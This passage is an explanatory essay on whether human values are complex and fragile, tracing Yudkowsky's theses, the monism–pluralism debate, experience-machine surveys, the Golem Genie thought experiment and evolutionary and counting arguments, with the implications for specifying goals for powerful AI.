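# Are human values complex, and why do some thinkers expect them to be simple?

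## What the complexity and fragility theses claim

Complexity of value is the thesis that a full description of what humans value is long, and that no one can compress it into one or a few simple rules. Fragility of value is the thesis that someone who pursues a description of value with a small part missing or wrong can lose most or all of the value. Philosophers have long argued over the substance of the complexity thesis, for example in debating whether pleasure is the only good. The modern wording of both theses comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. He put them forward between 2007 and 2009 while discussing what goals people could safely give to a very capable machine, so many of the standard examples involve machines.

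### Trying to define "worthwhile happiness"

One of these examples appears in Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia-style article, written mostly by Yudkowsky, on a website about mathematics and AI. Someone wants a machine to bring about worthwhile happiness and must define the phrase. The first attempt allows a universe packed with tiny learning programs, each receiving a high reward (the number that such a program adjusts its behaviour to increase). After further explanation and some labelled examples, the result is a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. More explanation leads to a human being in a holodeck, the simulated environment of *Star Trek*, among hallucinated friends. The person then has to add that believing true things matters and that relationships should be real, and to specify which real relationships are good to be happy about.

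The questions continue because each answer contains something that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Nobody could deduce "the friends must exist" from "it must be a human brain". Yudkowsky calls this "a very bad example that may nonetheless provide an important intuition". He wrote both sides of the conversation, so it isn't evidence that the questions would go on for thousands of rounds rather than stop after the sixth. He compares the job to writing a rule by hand that recognises pictures of cats, which he considers impossible. The comparison doesn't rule out a machine learning the rule from examples, which matters for what the thesis says.

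### Measuring the length of a description

"Complex" has a mathematical sense here. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a string of binary digits x and a fixed general-purpose computer U, *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) gives the definition as

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

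that is, the smallest length |p| among all the programs p that make U print x and then stop. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a tiny K, because a one-line loop prints them. A million digits from coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million. The shortest program for them is more or less a copy of the digits, and mathematicians call such a string incompressible.

A string's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, depends on the choice of computer, but for any two computers the difference is at most a fixed amount. That amount can be large. One person can say "worthwhile happiness" to another in two words because the listener's human brain fills in the rest, whereas the complexity thesis concerns how much one would have to write for something without that brain. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, and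 a philosopher's failure to find a short description of value doesn't prove that none exists.

### Intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility

Yudkowsky breaks the thesis into three propositions. One is intrinsic complexity, the claim that the properties people want the world to have amount to many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. The happiness dialogue illustrates this claim.

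Incompressibility is the claim that attempts to reduce these values to an elegant principle fail, as he thinks Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure failed, and that no simple instruction to a machine will happen to produce outcomes of high value. His main reason is a counting argument that very few long strings have short descriptions.

According to the fragility thesis, if a machine follows an exact, 1000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value it produces falls rapidly as the specification is altered. A machine with 950 of the 1000 bytes may produce 0% of the value rather than 95%. Arbital's example is a specification that covers everything about a life well lived except that someone has to be conscious to experience it.

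Someone can accept some of these theses and reject others, though people tend to accept or reject them all together. If intrinsic complexity is true, no simple rule generates the facts about value. It follows almost directly that no elegant principle sums them up, which is half of incompressibility. The other half, the claim about simple instructions, doesn't follow. A gardener may love forty plants for forty unrelated reasons and still get most of what she wants by telling an assistant to water the beds every evening. Likewise, human values could form a very long list, and a short instruction aimed at one item could still happen to achieve most of the others. Whether such an instruction exists depends on how the world works as well as on what people value.

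Calling human values "incompressible" is also a stronger claim than the thesis requires. A million-line description that can be cut to half a million lines is compressible in the mathematical sense, but it still isn't a simple rule.

Values can also be incompressible without being fragile. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Wei Dai (2010) grants that people have many values that don't reduce to each other, but says that most of them don't seem to scale well with resources. If people had a whole galaxy's resources, they might satisfy nearly all their desires with a small share and have only a few left that could always use more. A machine with just those few values might then deliver almost everything people want, even though the full list of human values would be no shorter. Dai is unsure whether human values are like this.

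Fragility is a claim about how values combine, and the argument assumes, as Dai says, that they add up. Suppose there are a hundred values, each satisfied to a degree between 0 and 1. If total value is the sum of these degrees, a machine that ignores one value loses at most one point out of a possible hundred. If total value is the product, a single zero makes the total zero, even though the number of values is the same.

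The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* illustrates fragility with a well-known comparison to a telephone number. Dialling nine out of ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend, because the digits identify a line only together, and similar numbers needn't belong to similar people. But ten digits carry only about 33 bits of information, so the example shows fragility with very little complexity. As an argument, it also assumes what is in dispute, since some descriptions tolerate errors. A cook who leaves the parsley out of a recipe still has dinner. Defenders of fragility have to show that value is more like the telephone number than the recipe.

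### Where the claims come from

The thesis grew out of posts that Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog about human reasoning. His 2007 posts covered the difference between ends and means and the hidden complexity of wishes. He named the fragility claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009), where he asserts that any future without a detailed inheritance from human morals, and from the standards by which people revise their morals, "will contain almost nothing of worth". The post mostly states this conclusion. Yudkowsky writes that defending it would take him back through about 75% of his earlier posts, which he assumes readers know. He adds that leaving out a single component of human values would not always destroy all value, but that there is more than one component whose omission would.

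The wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of the blog, had an entry on the thesis by January 2010, when Dai quoted it. That early version gave two reasons the thesis matters. The first was that critics of rationality tend to picture rational people as caring only about something simple, such as their own pleasure, and then conclude that rationality would make us give up everything else we value. The second was that people who underestimate the complexity of value will underestimate the difficulty of building "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for a powerful AI with good goals. Yudkowsky presented the thesis at an academic conference in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). The fullest statement is the Arbital article, which he and others last updated in April 2016.

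Statements of the fragility thesis vary in strength. According to the LessWrong wiki, losing a small part of our values "could lead to results that most of us would now consider as ...". This is much milder than saying that the result would have "almost nothing of worth", or that 95% of the specification would yield 0% of the value. A future could be unacceptable because it is deeply unjust, for example, and still contain a great deal of good, so evidence for the mild version doesn't automatically support the strong one.

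### Four things that "human values" may mean

"What humans value" can mean at least four different things. *Don't use the phrase "human values"* (2025) argues that the phrase blurs the difference between what people prefer and what is morally good, doesn't specify which humans it refers to, and often carries an unstated assumption, for instance that everyone would come to value the same things given enough time and information.

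"Human values" may mean the motives people have now. John Wentworth (2025) uses the term in roughly this way in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*. He suggests finding your values by noticing what feels "yummy" when you imagine it. His own examples include a great night of dancing, some dishes at particular restaurants and a mathematical framework for the internal structure of minds. He distinguishes values from "goodness", by which he means the messages people spread about what others should value. One reader objected that helping sick friends is among his considered values, yet he finds the thought of going out to buy groceries for one mostly annoying.

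That reader has in mind the values people would keep after reflection. Philosophers call the end point "reflective equilibrium". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person reaches it by revising principles and judgements until they agree with each other, in the light of the relevant arguments and theories. The result needn't be as complicated as the starting point. Somebody might think hard about boredom and decide that it's a mood to manage and shouldn't shape the far future.

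"Human values" may also mean what is good regardless of what anyone thinks. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, and anti-realism denies this. If realism is right, the good could be simple even if human motives are complex. The LessWrong wiki similarly allows that perhaps only some human values are morally relevant, and that those might form a manageable subset.

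Finally, people use the phrase for the goal one would give a powerful machine. That goal may differ from what the phrase means in its other uses, since somebody has to write it down and live with the consequences of a mistake. A commenter on the Arbital article argues that even if every human were certain of wanting only as much diamond as possible, we would be nowhere near ready to commit irrevocably to one concrete specification of that wish. The reply is that the complexity of values still matters for policy, because it affects modest tasks too. If there were simple, robust ways to tell good results from catastrophic ones on everyday tasks, people could build a machine that carries out limited orders and leave decisions about humanity's future for later. But if a machine needs a subtle grasp of human wishes even to paint all the cars pink without filling galaxies with pink cars, people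 can't postpone dealing with the complexity of values.

People often switch between these meanings partway through an argument. For example, they start from the many drives that evolution gave people, which are present motives, and conclude that goodness has no simple principle or that a safe machine needs an enormous list of goals. Each step may be right, but each needs its own premise, so this section states which meaning each argument below uses. Wentworth's *The ambiguity of "human values" is a feature, not a bug* (2025) defends leaving the term vague. He says newcomers want to debate which values an AI should have, when the hard part is getting a mind to pursue any chosen target at all. He also wants a placeholder for something he can't yet define. That seems reasonable in engineering, but it works badly for asking whether human values are complex, because the answer may be yes for present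 motives and no for what is good.

### Ends, means and the number of values

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something wanted for what it brings. Only terminal values count towards complexity, since a single aim such as survival can produce endless subgoals. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, people may value freedom for its own sake, but also because it often makes them a little happier. In Arbital's thought experiment, a very powerful agent that cared only about happiness would set a large number of brains to maximum happiness and leave freedom out. Anyone who finds something missing from that outcome values freedom for more than its effect on happiness.

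Value monism holds that there is only one ultimate value. Hedonism, the best-known monist view, says that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Pluralists hold that there are several values, which don't reduce to each other or to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* calls a "supervalue". The entry says that monism has the advantage of being simpler but may not capture what ethical life is really like. It also says that pluralists have to explain how different basic values relate and how anyone can compare them.

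Pluralism and complexity of value are different claims, and neither implies the other. A theory with two precisely defined values is pluralist but short. Judging by the dialogue with the machine, a monist whose only value is worthwhile happiness may need a very long theory to specify it. Evidence that people care about more than one thing therefore supports pluralism directly, but it supports complexity only with further argument.

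### A step beyond orthogonality

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary, highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. If such a machine is possible, then making a machine intelligent isn't enough to make it good.

The complexity of value thesis, as Arbital presents it, is that the right goal is not about as short as "make diamonds". This is a further claim because paperclip maximisers could be possible even if the right goal were short enough for a careful programmer to type in. Arbital supports the thesis by contrasting values with facts. Finding out the truth seems to have a compact core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that match the evidence. Natural selection gave humans enough of that core to find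 fruit and avoid snakes, and the same abilities later allowed them to work out general relativity. If value has no such core, a machine that gets a varied set of moral problems right may still fail the next one that is unlike them.

Yudkowsky also says that complexity requires orthogonality. This holds for the goal one would give a machine, because if every sufficiently intelligent mind did the right thing, nobody would have to specify that goal. It doesn't hold for the other meanings of "human values". People's present motives, for example, could be very complicated even if all intelligent minds ended up sharing them.

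### What would make the thesis true

The Arbital article ends by defining the thesis more cautiously than the slogans do. It is true if no workable and acceptable method of AI development offers a reliably knowable way to briefly specify a machine's "object-level preferences" so that running the machine achieves enough of the possible value, on reasonable definitions of value. "Enough" could mean 90%, or even 20%. Because the specification must be reliably knowable, a short formula for value that nobody could recognise as correct wouldn't refute the thesis.

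The thesis mentions acceptable methods because a tiny program, with perhaps a hundred states, might pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one turned out similar to humanity. The Kolmogorov complexity of human values would then, strictly speaking, be low. Yudkowsky excludes such a program because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would do terrible things to the minds inside it. The thesis is therefore about descriptions that people could find and use, and the mathematical definition of complexity only approximates what it claims.

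The largest exemption comes from the word "object-level", which limits the claim to goals that directly specify what the world should be like, in the form "the one true goal is X". Arbital exempts what it calls "meta" solutions, which Yudkowsky explains in a comment as anything that adds a level of indirection. Examples are a machine that learns values from labelled data and asks about ambiguous cases, or one that models what people want and acts on the model. The program for such a machine might be fairly short, because the machine would get the long part of the description from human minds. So someone can believe both that human values are extremely complex and that there is a simple recipe for respecting them.

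The fragility thesis also doesn't imply that a very good future is unlikely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the long-term future, rejects that inference even though it starts from the premise that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable value. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers were aiming at flight. This doesn't settle how well a machine could aim at human values. Arbital lists the rules for learning them as an unsolved problem and warns that labelled examples may leave 50 of the 1000 bytes undetermined.

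## Thought experiments about what people value

Most of the case that people value several different things rests on judgements about imagined situations. A philosopher describes a life or world with plenty of one good and none of another, and asks whether anything is missing. The answers are most directly evidence of what people want, now or after reflection. We need a further premise to treat them as evidence of what is good regardless of what anyone thinks.

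### Frankena's list and how to test it

In *Ethics* (1973), the American philosopher William Frankena listed things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list, which Arbital quotes in full, includes life and consciousness, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love and friendship, fairness in who gets what, achievement, self-expression, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation.

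A long list of things people value is weak evidence that human values are complex, because many of the items could be means to one of the others. One way to check whether an item is only a means is to imagine a better one. If a person wants A only because it leads to B, she should be willing to give up A for something that leads to B more effectively.

Arbital's very powerful agent that cares only about happiness drops freedom in this way, and the same can happen in a less extreme case. Suppose a government can make people slightly happier by letting them choose their own jobs. A minister who cares only about happiness and one who cares about freedom would both support this, so their votes don't show which minister is which. Then someone invents a harmless drug that makes people happier than free choice does, but it works only if officials assign the jobs. The minister who cares only about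 happiness switches to the drug without regret. Most people would feel that the citizens had lost something, so freedom doesn't seem to reduce to happiness. Happiness doesn't reduce to freedom either, since people who are free but miserable lack something that more freedom wouldn't give them.

Some items may fail the test. A shopkeeper who wants a good name only because it brings in customers would stop caring about it if she owned the only shop in town. The test also compares just two goods at a time, so it can't rule out that people want both freedom and happiness for the sake of some third thing. And it can fail to show that one good is made up of others. The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that aesthetic enjoyment didn't need its own place on a list of goods because it was a blend of pleasure and insight into the object. Frankena's list could shrink a good deal in this way and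 still have more than one item.

### Ross's duties and goods

Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930) contains the classic pluralist theory, which holds that people have several basic duties with no single principle behind them. Ross called these prima facie duties, meaning that each counts in favour of an act and settles what to do unless a weightier duty opposes it. He listed keeping promises, making up for wrongs one has done, returning kindnesses, seeing that people get the happiness they deserve, helping others, improving oneself and not harming others. Someone who has promised to meet a friend may have to break the promise to help the victims of an accident. On Ross's view, the promise still counts for something, which is why she owes the friend an explanation afterwards. Ross gave no formula for deciding which duty is weightier and left that to judgement in each case.

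Ross was a pluralist about goods as well as duties, though a theory can have many duties and only one good. In *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, Heathwood (2015) lists Ross's goods as virtue, knowledge, pleasure that is innocent and deserved, and the matching of pleasure and pain to virtue and vice. Ross argued for these goods by comparing whole universes. In one comparison, two universes have equal amounts of pleasure, but everybody is thoroughly virtuous in one and vicious in the other. If the virtuous universe is better, pleasure can't be the only good. In another comparison, two universes have equal amounts of virtue, but one is full of intense pleasure and the other is full of intense pain. If the pleasant universe is better, virtue can't be the only good either.

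Because the universes in each pair differ in only one respect, people can judge which is better without weighing one good against another. Heathwood thinks such arguments are stronger when they concern how good a universe is than how well a life goes for the person living it. Many people feel that nothing can be good for a person who is entirely indifferent to it. Someone bored by every fact she learns may add knowledge to the universe without being any better off herself.

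Ross's theory lists only four goods, so any complexity in it has to come from its terms. "Innocent" and "deserved" would probably take a long time to define fully, because each depends on judgements about what people have done and what they owe each other.

### Nozick's experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick described the best-known case against hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks you to imagine that neuropsychologists have built a machine that can give you any experience you want. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and it would seem to you that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You would choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you wouldn't know you were in a tank. Nozick removes some ordinary reasons for refusing. For example, other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside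 and look after them. In the 1974 version people come out every two years to choose their next experiences, while in his 1989 version they enter for life.

If pleasure is the only thing that is good for a person, plugging into the machine is the better choice, because it supplies far more pleasure than ordinary life does. Nozick expected most readers to refuse, and he suggested three reasons. First, people want to do things, not just experience doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and somebody who has spent years in the tank is "an indeterminate blob", a phrase quoted in God and the Good Life's *The Experience Machine*, and is neither brave nor kind. Third, they want contact with something deeper than a world that humans made.

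The refusals don't strictly prove that hedonism is false, since people can want things that do them no good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Contact with reality matters to many people, and according to the argument, the best explanation is that it is good for them. For decades most philosophers thought this was enough to refute hedonism.

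It wouldn't refute monism, though. Some monists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, a view called desire satisfactionism. Heathwood points out that they can easily explain what is wrong with the machine. Most people want real friends and real achievements, and a person in the tank has neither.

### What people choose when researchers ask them

In a 2010 paper, *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question. He asked undergraduates with no background in philosophy to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine, and whether they would want to be unplugged. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of those who were told nothing about their real life chose reality. Only 13% did so when told that their real self was a prisoner in a maximum security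 prison, and 50% when told that their real self was a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things to stay as they are. He argued that people turn down Nozick's machine because they are attached to the life they have, and that they would be just as attached to it if it turned out to be a simulation. If that's right, their refusal is poor evidence that they value reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard names aversion to risk as another possible influence.

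His experiment had only 24 students in each group, so the 13% was three people. He also did not ask any of them Nozick's original question, so it is hard to say how much reversing the question changed the answers. In his scenarios the machine is the status quo, so the bias he describes would push people towards staying in it.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias in both directions. He surveyed first-year philosophy and marketing students in New Zealand, giving each a single scenario. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 66 (84%) preferred reality. Others read about a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now pick one for the rest of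 his life, and he won't remember choosing. Of the 77 students who read this version, about 55% said the machine would be best for him.

This is a large shift, but status quo bias may explain only a little of it, because Weijers changed several things at once, including whose life was at stake. Isolating the effect of the status quo requires comparing Boris with an otherwise similar stranger who hasn't already spent half his life in a machine. The answers to those two scenarios were so close that chance could easily account for the difference (p = 0.457). The gap was wider in an earlier run, where 60% chose the machine for the stranger who had already spent half his life in one and 48% chose it for the other stranger, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Asking about somebody else and tidying up the story seem to have mattered at least as much as the status quo.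 Weijers concludes that his improved scenario provides no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that Boris's life in the machine is also far more enjoyable. Someone could think that reality is good for people but that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results fit this, since far more students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy and long, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three said Boris should choose reality. Of the other eight, seven had either ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

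The participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this omission is a serious mistake, and anyone even slightly unsure about hedonism should pick reality, because in this version choosing it meant giving up no pleasure. But Rowland had asked people to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself. It's hard to attribute those explanations to hedging. The experiment still can't show how much reality matters, because nobody had to give up any pleasure for it. In Weijers's experiment, choosing reality for Boris meant he would have less pleasure, and about 45% of participants still chose it.

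When people say they value reality, part of what they value may be other people. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), 42% of 140 Americans recruited online said that accepting a permanent place in an experience machine would be best for them. Another 101 people read that all their family and friends had already accepted machines of their own, so participants would lose contact with them either way. In that group, 68% would accept. Weijers takes this to mean that reality isn't so good without one's family. A hedonist can agree, since life outside the machine would be lonely. But many people also seem to want their actual friends rather than improved copies, and hedonism can't accommodate that preference.

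How the pleasure is produced also affects people's choices. In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% of participants would enter an experience machine, but 53% would accept a pill that produced similar pleasure. The pill may be more acceptable because it leaves people's perception of the world intact, or because it is a more familiar way of changing how they feel. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

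Philosophers answer much as Weijers's students did. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of the profession (*Survey Results*), 77% of 1,642 respondents said or leaned towards saying that they wouldn't enter the machine, and 13% that they would. The question was "would you enter?", which someone might answer with her children in mind. In *Editors' thoughts*, the survey's organisers, Bourget and Chalmers, write that perhaps they should have asked whether entering is rational. Philosophical training may not help people answer much more consistently. When Guido Löhr tested philosophers on several versions of the machine in 2018, they were only slightly more consistent than other people.

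Status quo bias offers another explanation of why people refuse the experience machine, so their refusals are weaker evidence that reality is good for people. It doesn't support hedonism, because a person who cared only about pleasure would move to whichever life had more of it. Whether the preference for one's present life counts as a bias also depends on the question. The preference may distort answers about what is good regardless of anyone's attitudes, but if the question is what motivates people, then those attached to particular friends, projects and memories want something besides pleasure.

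### The Golem Genie

The experience machine concerns one person's life. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) ask what would happen if a moral theory governed everything. They imagine an unstoppably powerful genie with no common sense, which announces that it will return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone tells it. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what people tell it to do.

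Suppose you tell the genie to follow hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that one should produce as much pleasure as possible. The genie uses all available matter to build copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each endlessly reliving the most pleasant possible experience. Defining pleasure as something that happens in human brains doesn't help much. Neuroscientists describe pleasure as a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to a sensation, so the genie could rewire everyone to feel the maximum gloss while lying motionless on the ground.

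If the genie follows negative utilitarianism, the view that people should minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everybody, because there can be no human suffering without humans.

Desire satisfaction is also a flawed goal for the genie, although it sounds safer because it seems to leave people in charge of what they get. A person's preferences are often inconsistent, and satisfying one person's desires often means frustrating another's. The genie can avoid both problems by altering people's brains until all they want is to lie quietly on the ground, and then letting them do so. Lists of rules also do badly, because two rules can conflict and no list covers every situation.

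The universe of tiny blissful minds follows from applying hedonism literally, so a hedonist has to either accept it or admit that something besides pleasure matters. The rewired brains seem to result more from a gap in the instructions. A desire satisfactionist could tell the genie to satisfy the desires people have today and leave their brains alone, though she would then have to say what to do when those desires conflict. Muehlhauser and Helm still conclude by recommending versions of desire satisfactionism based on what people would want under ideal conditions.

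The thought experiment is also a problem for pluralists. A genie given Frankena's list would need to know how much peace to give up for how much adventure, which the list doesn't specify. The thought experiment shows that nobody has yet written down a moral theory that people would be willing to see enforced literally. This supports the complexity thesis as a claim about the goal one would give a powerful machine, but a short and acceptable theory might still exist that no one has found.

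### How monists reply

Monists can accept that people care about the things on Frankena's list. They can say that knowledge and friendship bring pleasure so reliably that people come to mistake them for goods in themselves. The philosopher Roger Crisp adds that this belief may have been useful to our ancestors even if it is false. Matthew Silverstein goes further and argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay out of the experience machine.

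This reply isn't convincing as an account of what people want now, because how someone came to want something doesn't settle what they want today. A woman may have taken up the piano to please her parents and still love it for its own sake long after they have died. To keep pleasure as the only motive, Silverstein has to suppose that people who knowingly choose the less pleasant life are following an unconscious desire for pleasure, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes is unproven. The reply has better prospects as an account of what is good regardless of what people want. Even there, Heathwood warns that explaining away intuitions about value this way risks explaining away all of them, so the hedonist needs a reason to keep the intuition that pleasure is good.

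Other monists accept the whole list and look for one feature that makes everything on it good. Heathwood argues that this is what monism requires. A perfectionist may list a dozen ways in which human beings can excel, and her theory is still monist if each is good because it is a human excellence. A desire satisfactionist can say that friendship and freedom are good for people because people want them. The thought experiments don't refute this version of monism, but it gives little support to the hope that values are simple. A full description of what satisfies people's desires has to include everything they want, which may be as long and untidy as any pluralist's list. Hedonism comes much closer to making value simple, but the thought experiments count most strongly against it.

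Some monists object that judgements about such strange worlds aren't worth much, and they have evidence. In Weijers's study, about a third of the people who turned down Nozick's machine gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story, such as a worry that the machine might break down. Others cited responsibilities to their families, although the question was only about what would be good for the person choosing. These findings are good reason not to rest the case on the machine alone, and the same doubts apply to a genie with power over the whole universe.

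They matter less for cases closer to ordinary life. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. They are all deceiving him for their own gain, and he never finds out. Another man has exactly the same experiences, but his family and colleagues really do love and respect him. Most people think the second man has the better life. Disapproval of the deceivers may influence that judgement, but the case involves no futuristic machinery, and few people would be indifferent about which life they got.

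Monists also complain that pluralist lists look arbitrary. If the goods are accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and close relationships, why are those five on the list and not self-respect? Any answer would seem to name a feature that the five share, and that feature would then be the one real good. As Heathwood says, though, a monist may find it no easier to explain why pleasure is the only good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) also describes a pluralist objection to monism. A monist who finds that knowledge doesn't always lead to pleasure has to deny that knowledge is always good, whereas a pluralist can add it to the list. Monism seems to deserve some credit for assuming less, but not enough to outweigh a clear judgement that something is missing from a world of contented brains.

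The hardest problem for pluralists is how to weigh different goods against each other. Asking whether someone got more enjoyment or more understanding out of yesterday makes as little sense as asking whether the earth's speed is greater than its size. If two goods can't be compared, in some situations no choice between them would be justified. Some monists find that absurd and conclude that there is only one good.

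Even if there are several goods, some amounts of them can still be compared. Understanding Einstein's theory of relativity is surely better than enjoying one lick of a lollipop. Monists can also have trouble making comparisons. On one reading, John Stuart Mill thought that happiness was the only good and that it came from both higher and lower pleasures. There may be no fact about whether a little more of one kind of pleasure makes a person happier than a lot more of the other.

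Michael Stocker argues for pluralism about value by imagining a choice between a day on the beach and a day discussing philosophy. Even if the beach is the better choice, it seems reasonable to regret the lost understanding, whereas nobody who chooses a large milkshake regrets missing the medium one. Stocker thinks this shows that different goods are valuable in different ways. Heathwood replies that a hedonist can also explain the regret, because the pleasures of sunbathing and philosophy are so different that a person could reasonably miss one while enjoying the other.

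So the weighing problem doesn't refute pluralism, but Ross's appeal to judgement leaves much unexplained. That gap gives little reason to expect a short description of value. If there are facts about how much of one good is worth how much of another, and no simple rule generates them, a full description of value would have to include those facts as well as the list of goods.

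## Arguments from evolution and from probability

The thought experiments suggest that people want many different things, but a critic can always reply that nobody has looked hard enough for the short formula behind those wants. Supporters of the complexity thesis expect that search to fail for two general reasons. One is how natural selection produced human motives, and the other is that very few long descriptions have a much shorter equivalent.

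### How selection produced many motives

Yudkowsky gives the evolutionary argument in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). The "god" of the title is natural selection, and human desires are the pieces into which its single criterion of success broke. The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves in later generations, either through an animal's own young or through relatives who carry the same genes. Biologists call success at this inclusive genetic fitness. Nothing else counts, so even steel skin wouldn't spread if it reduced an animal's reproduction by 1%.
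2. None of our ancestors' brains could represent that criterion. Nobody understood natural selection until the nineteenth century, or inclusive fitness until the twentieth.
3. Selection therefore produced brains that found many separate things rewarding, such as food, sex, allies and winning arguments, because those things tended to lead to descendants.
4. These drives operate without reference to where they came from. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding.
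5. Nothing therefore requires the drives to reduce to a single one.

A taste for sugar shows how this works. An ancestor who ate sweet fruit in autumn stored fat, which helped her survive the winter, mate in spring and have a child in summer. She couldn't have worked out that chain of causes, but she only needed to like the taste and pick the fruit. The same taste now leads people to eat chocolate whether or not it helps them reproduce. People who learn where the taste came from still like chocolate for its own sake, rather than as a means of reproducing.

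Selection could in principle have produced a creature whose only motive was to have descendants. It would eat without needing to feel hungry, because it believed that eating would help it have descendants, and it would give up sweets once they reduced its chances. Yudkowsky argues that no such creatures exist because animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan in a general way. Selection can't redesign a whole brain at once, and using planning to pursue the old rewards took a much smaller change.

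The first four steps are hard to dispute, and the popularity of contraception shows that people don't aim at genetic fitness. The fifth removes one reason for expecting unity, because a single criterion of selection needn't produce a single motive, but it doesn't show that the motives have nothing in common. A hedonist can say that selection attached one thing, pleasure, to many triggers. The list of triggers could then be very long while the only good remained simple. Yudkowsky's talk of rewards suggests this picture. The evidence against it is that people seem to want the friends and the achievements themselves, as their refusals of the experience machine suggest. So the evolutionary argument can't rule out hedonism without the thought experiments.

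The argument also doesn't establish how many drives there are. Yudkowsky's "a thousand shards of desire" is a figure of speech, and ten well-defined drives would satisfy all five steps, though a description of them would still fit on a page. The argument doesn't settle whether we should trust evolved moral beliefs either, which is the question behind the debunking arguments that Dale and Saad discuss in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*.

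### Counting short descriptions

Arbital admits that no single demonstration refutes every proposal for reducing value to a simple principle. Its main reason for expecting them all to fail is a counting argument. A byte is eight binary digits, so there are 2^8000 different strings of 1000 bytes. There are only about 2^7920 programs of 990 bytes or fewer, and each of them produces at most one string. The share of 1000-byte strings that such a program can produce is therefore at most about

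2^7920 / 2^8000 = 1 / 2^80,

or one in roughly a million billion billion. Arbital's own figure, "fewer than 1 in 1024", is true but far too cautious, because it roughly matches a saving of ten binary digits rather than ten bytes. For programs of ten bytes or fewer, the share is about one in 2^7920, a number more than two thousand digits long.

The arithmetic is sound, but human values aren't a string drawn at random. A thousand bytes of English text compress easily because some letters and words are much more common than others. A long table of planetary positions also has a short description, because the planets follow a few laws, but an astronomer before Kepler could have used the counting argument to conclude that no such description existed.

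Applying the counting argument to values therefore requires a separate reason to think that values resemble a random string, and evolution provides part of that reason. If selection produced different drives in response to different problems, knowing that people like sugar is little help in predicting whether they like music, and a list of unrelated facts is hard to compress. But the drives also share a history and a brain, so they probably have some patterns in common. The counting argument adds little to the evolutionary one beyond a reminder that we can't assume a short description exists.

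### Whether reflection would simplify human values

Even if evolution gave people many unrelated motives, they might not want to keep them all. Wei Dai objected in 2011 that the evolutionary argument is about the motives people have now. He saw no reason, evolutionary or otherwise, why a person's values must be complex if they are what she would endorse in reflective equilibrium. Much of what looks like valuing could be mere behaviour that she would disown after enough thought.

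Some of the complexity in human motivation is surely irrelevant to human values. Dai's examples are that some people with Tourette syndrome curse at random and that some people easily become addicted to gambling. Few would include either in a description of what those people value.

Other motives are harder to dismiss. A reader asked Dai whether he would really discard boredom, sympathy for other people, or the wish not to have an outside agent shape his life too thoroughly. Dai thought he might. He felt boredom, but he sometimes wished he felt it less, and he saw no clear reason to turn the feeling into a preference about the future. If he disliked a future in which everyone enjoys the same thing over and over, he thought it was because he was averse to things that are too easy. He could explain this aversion only as a wish to show other people that he likes a challenge, which didn't seem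 to him a good basis for his real preferences.

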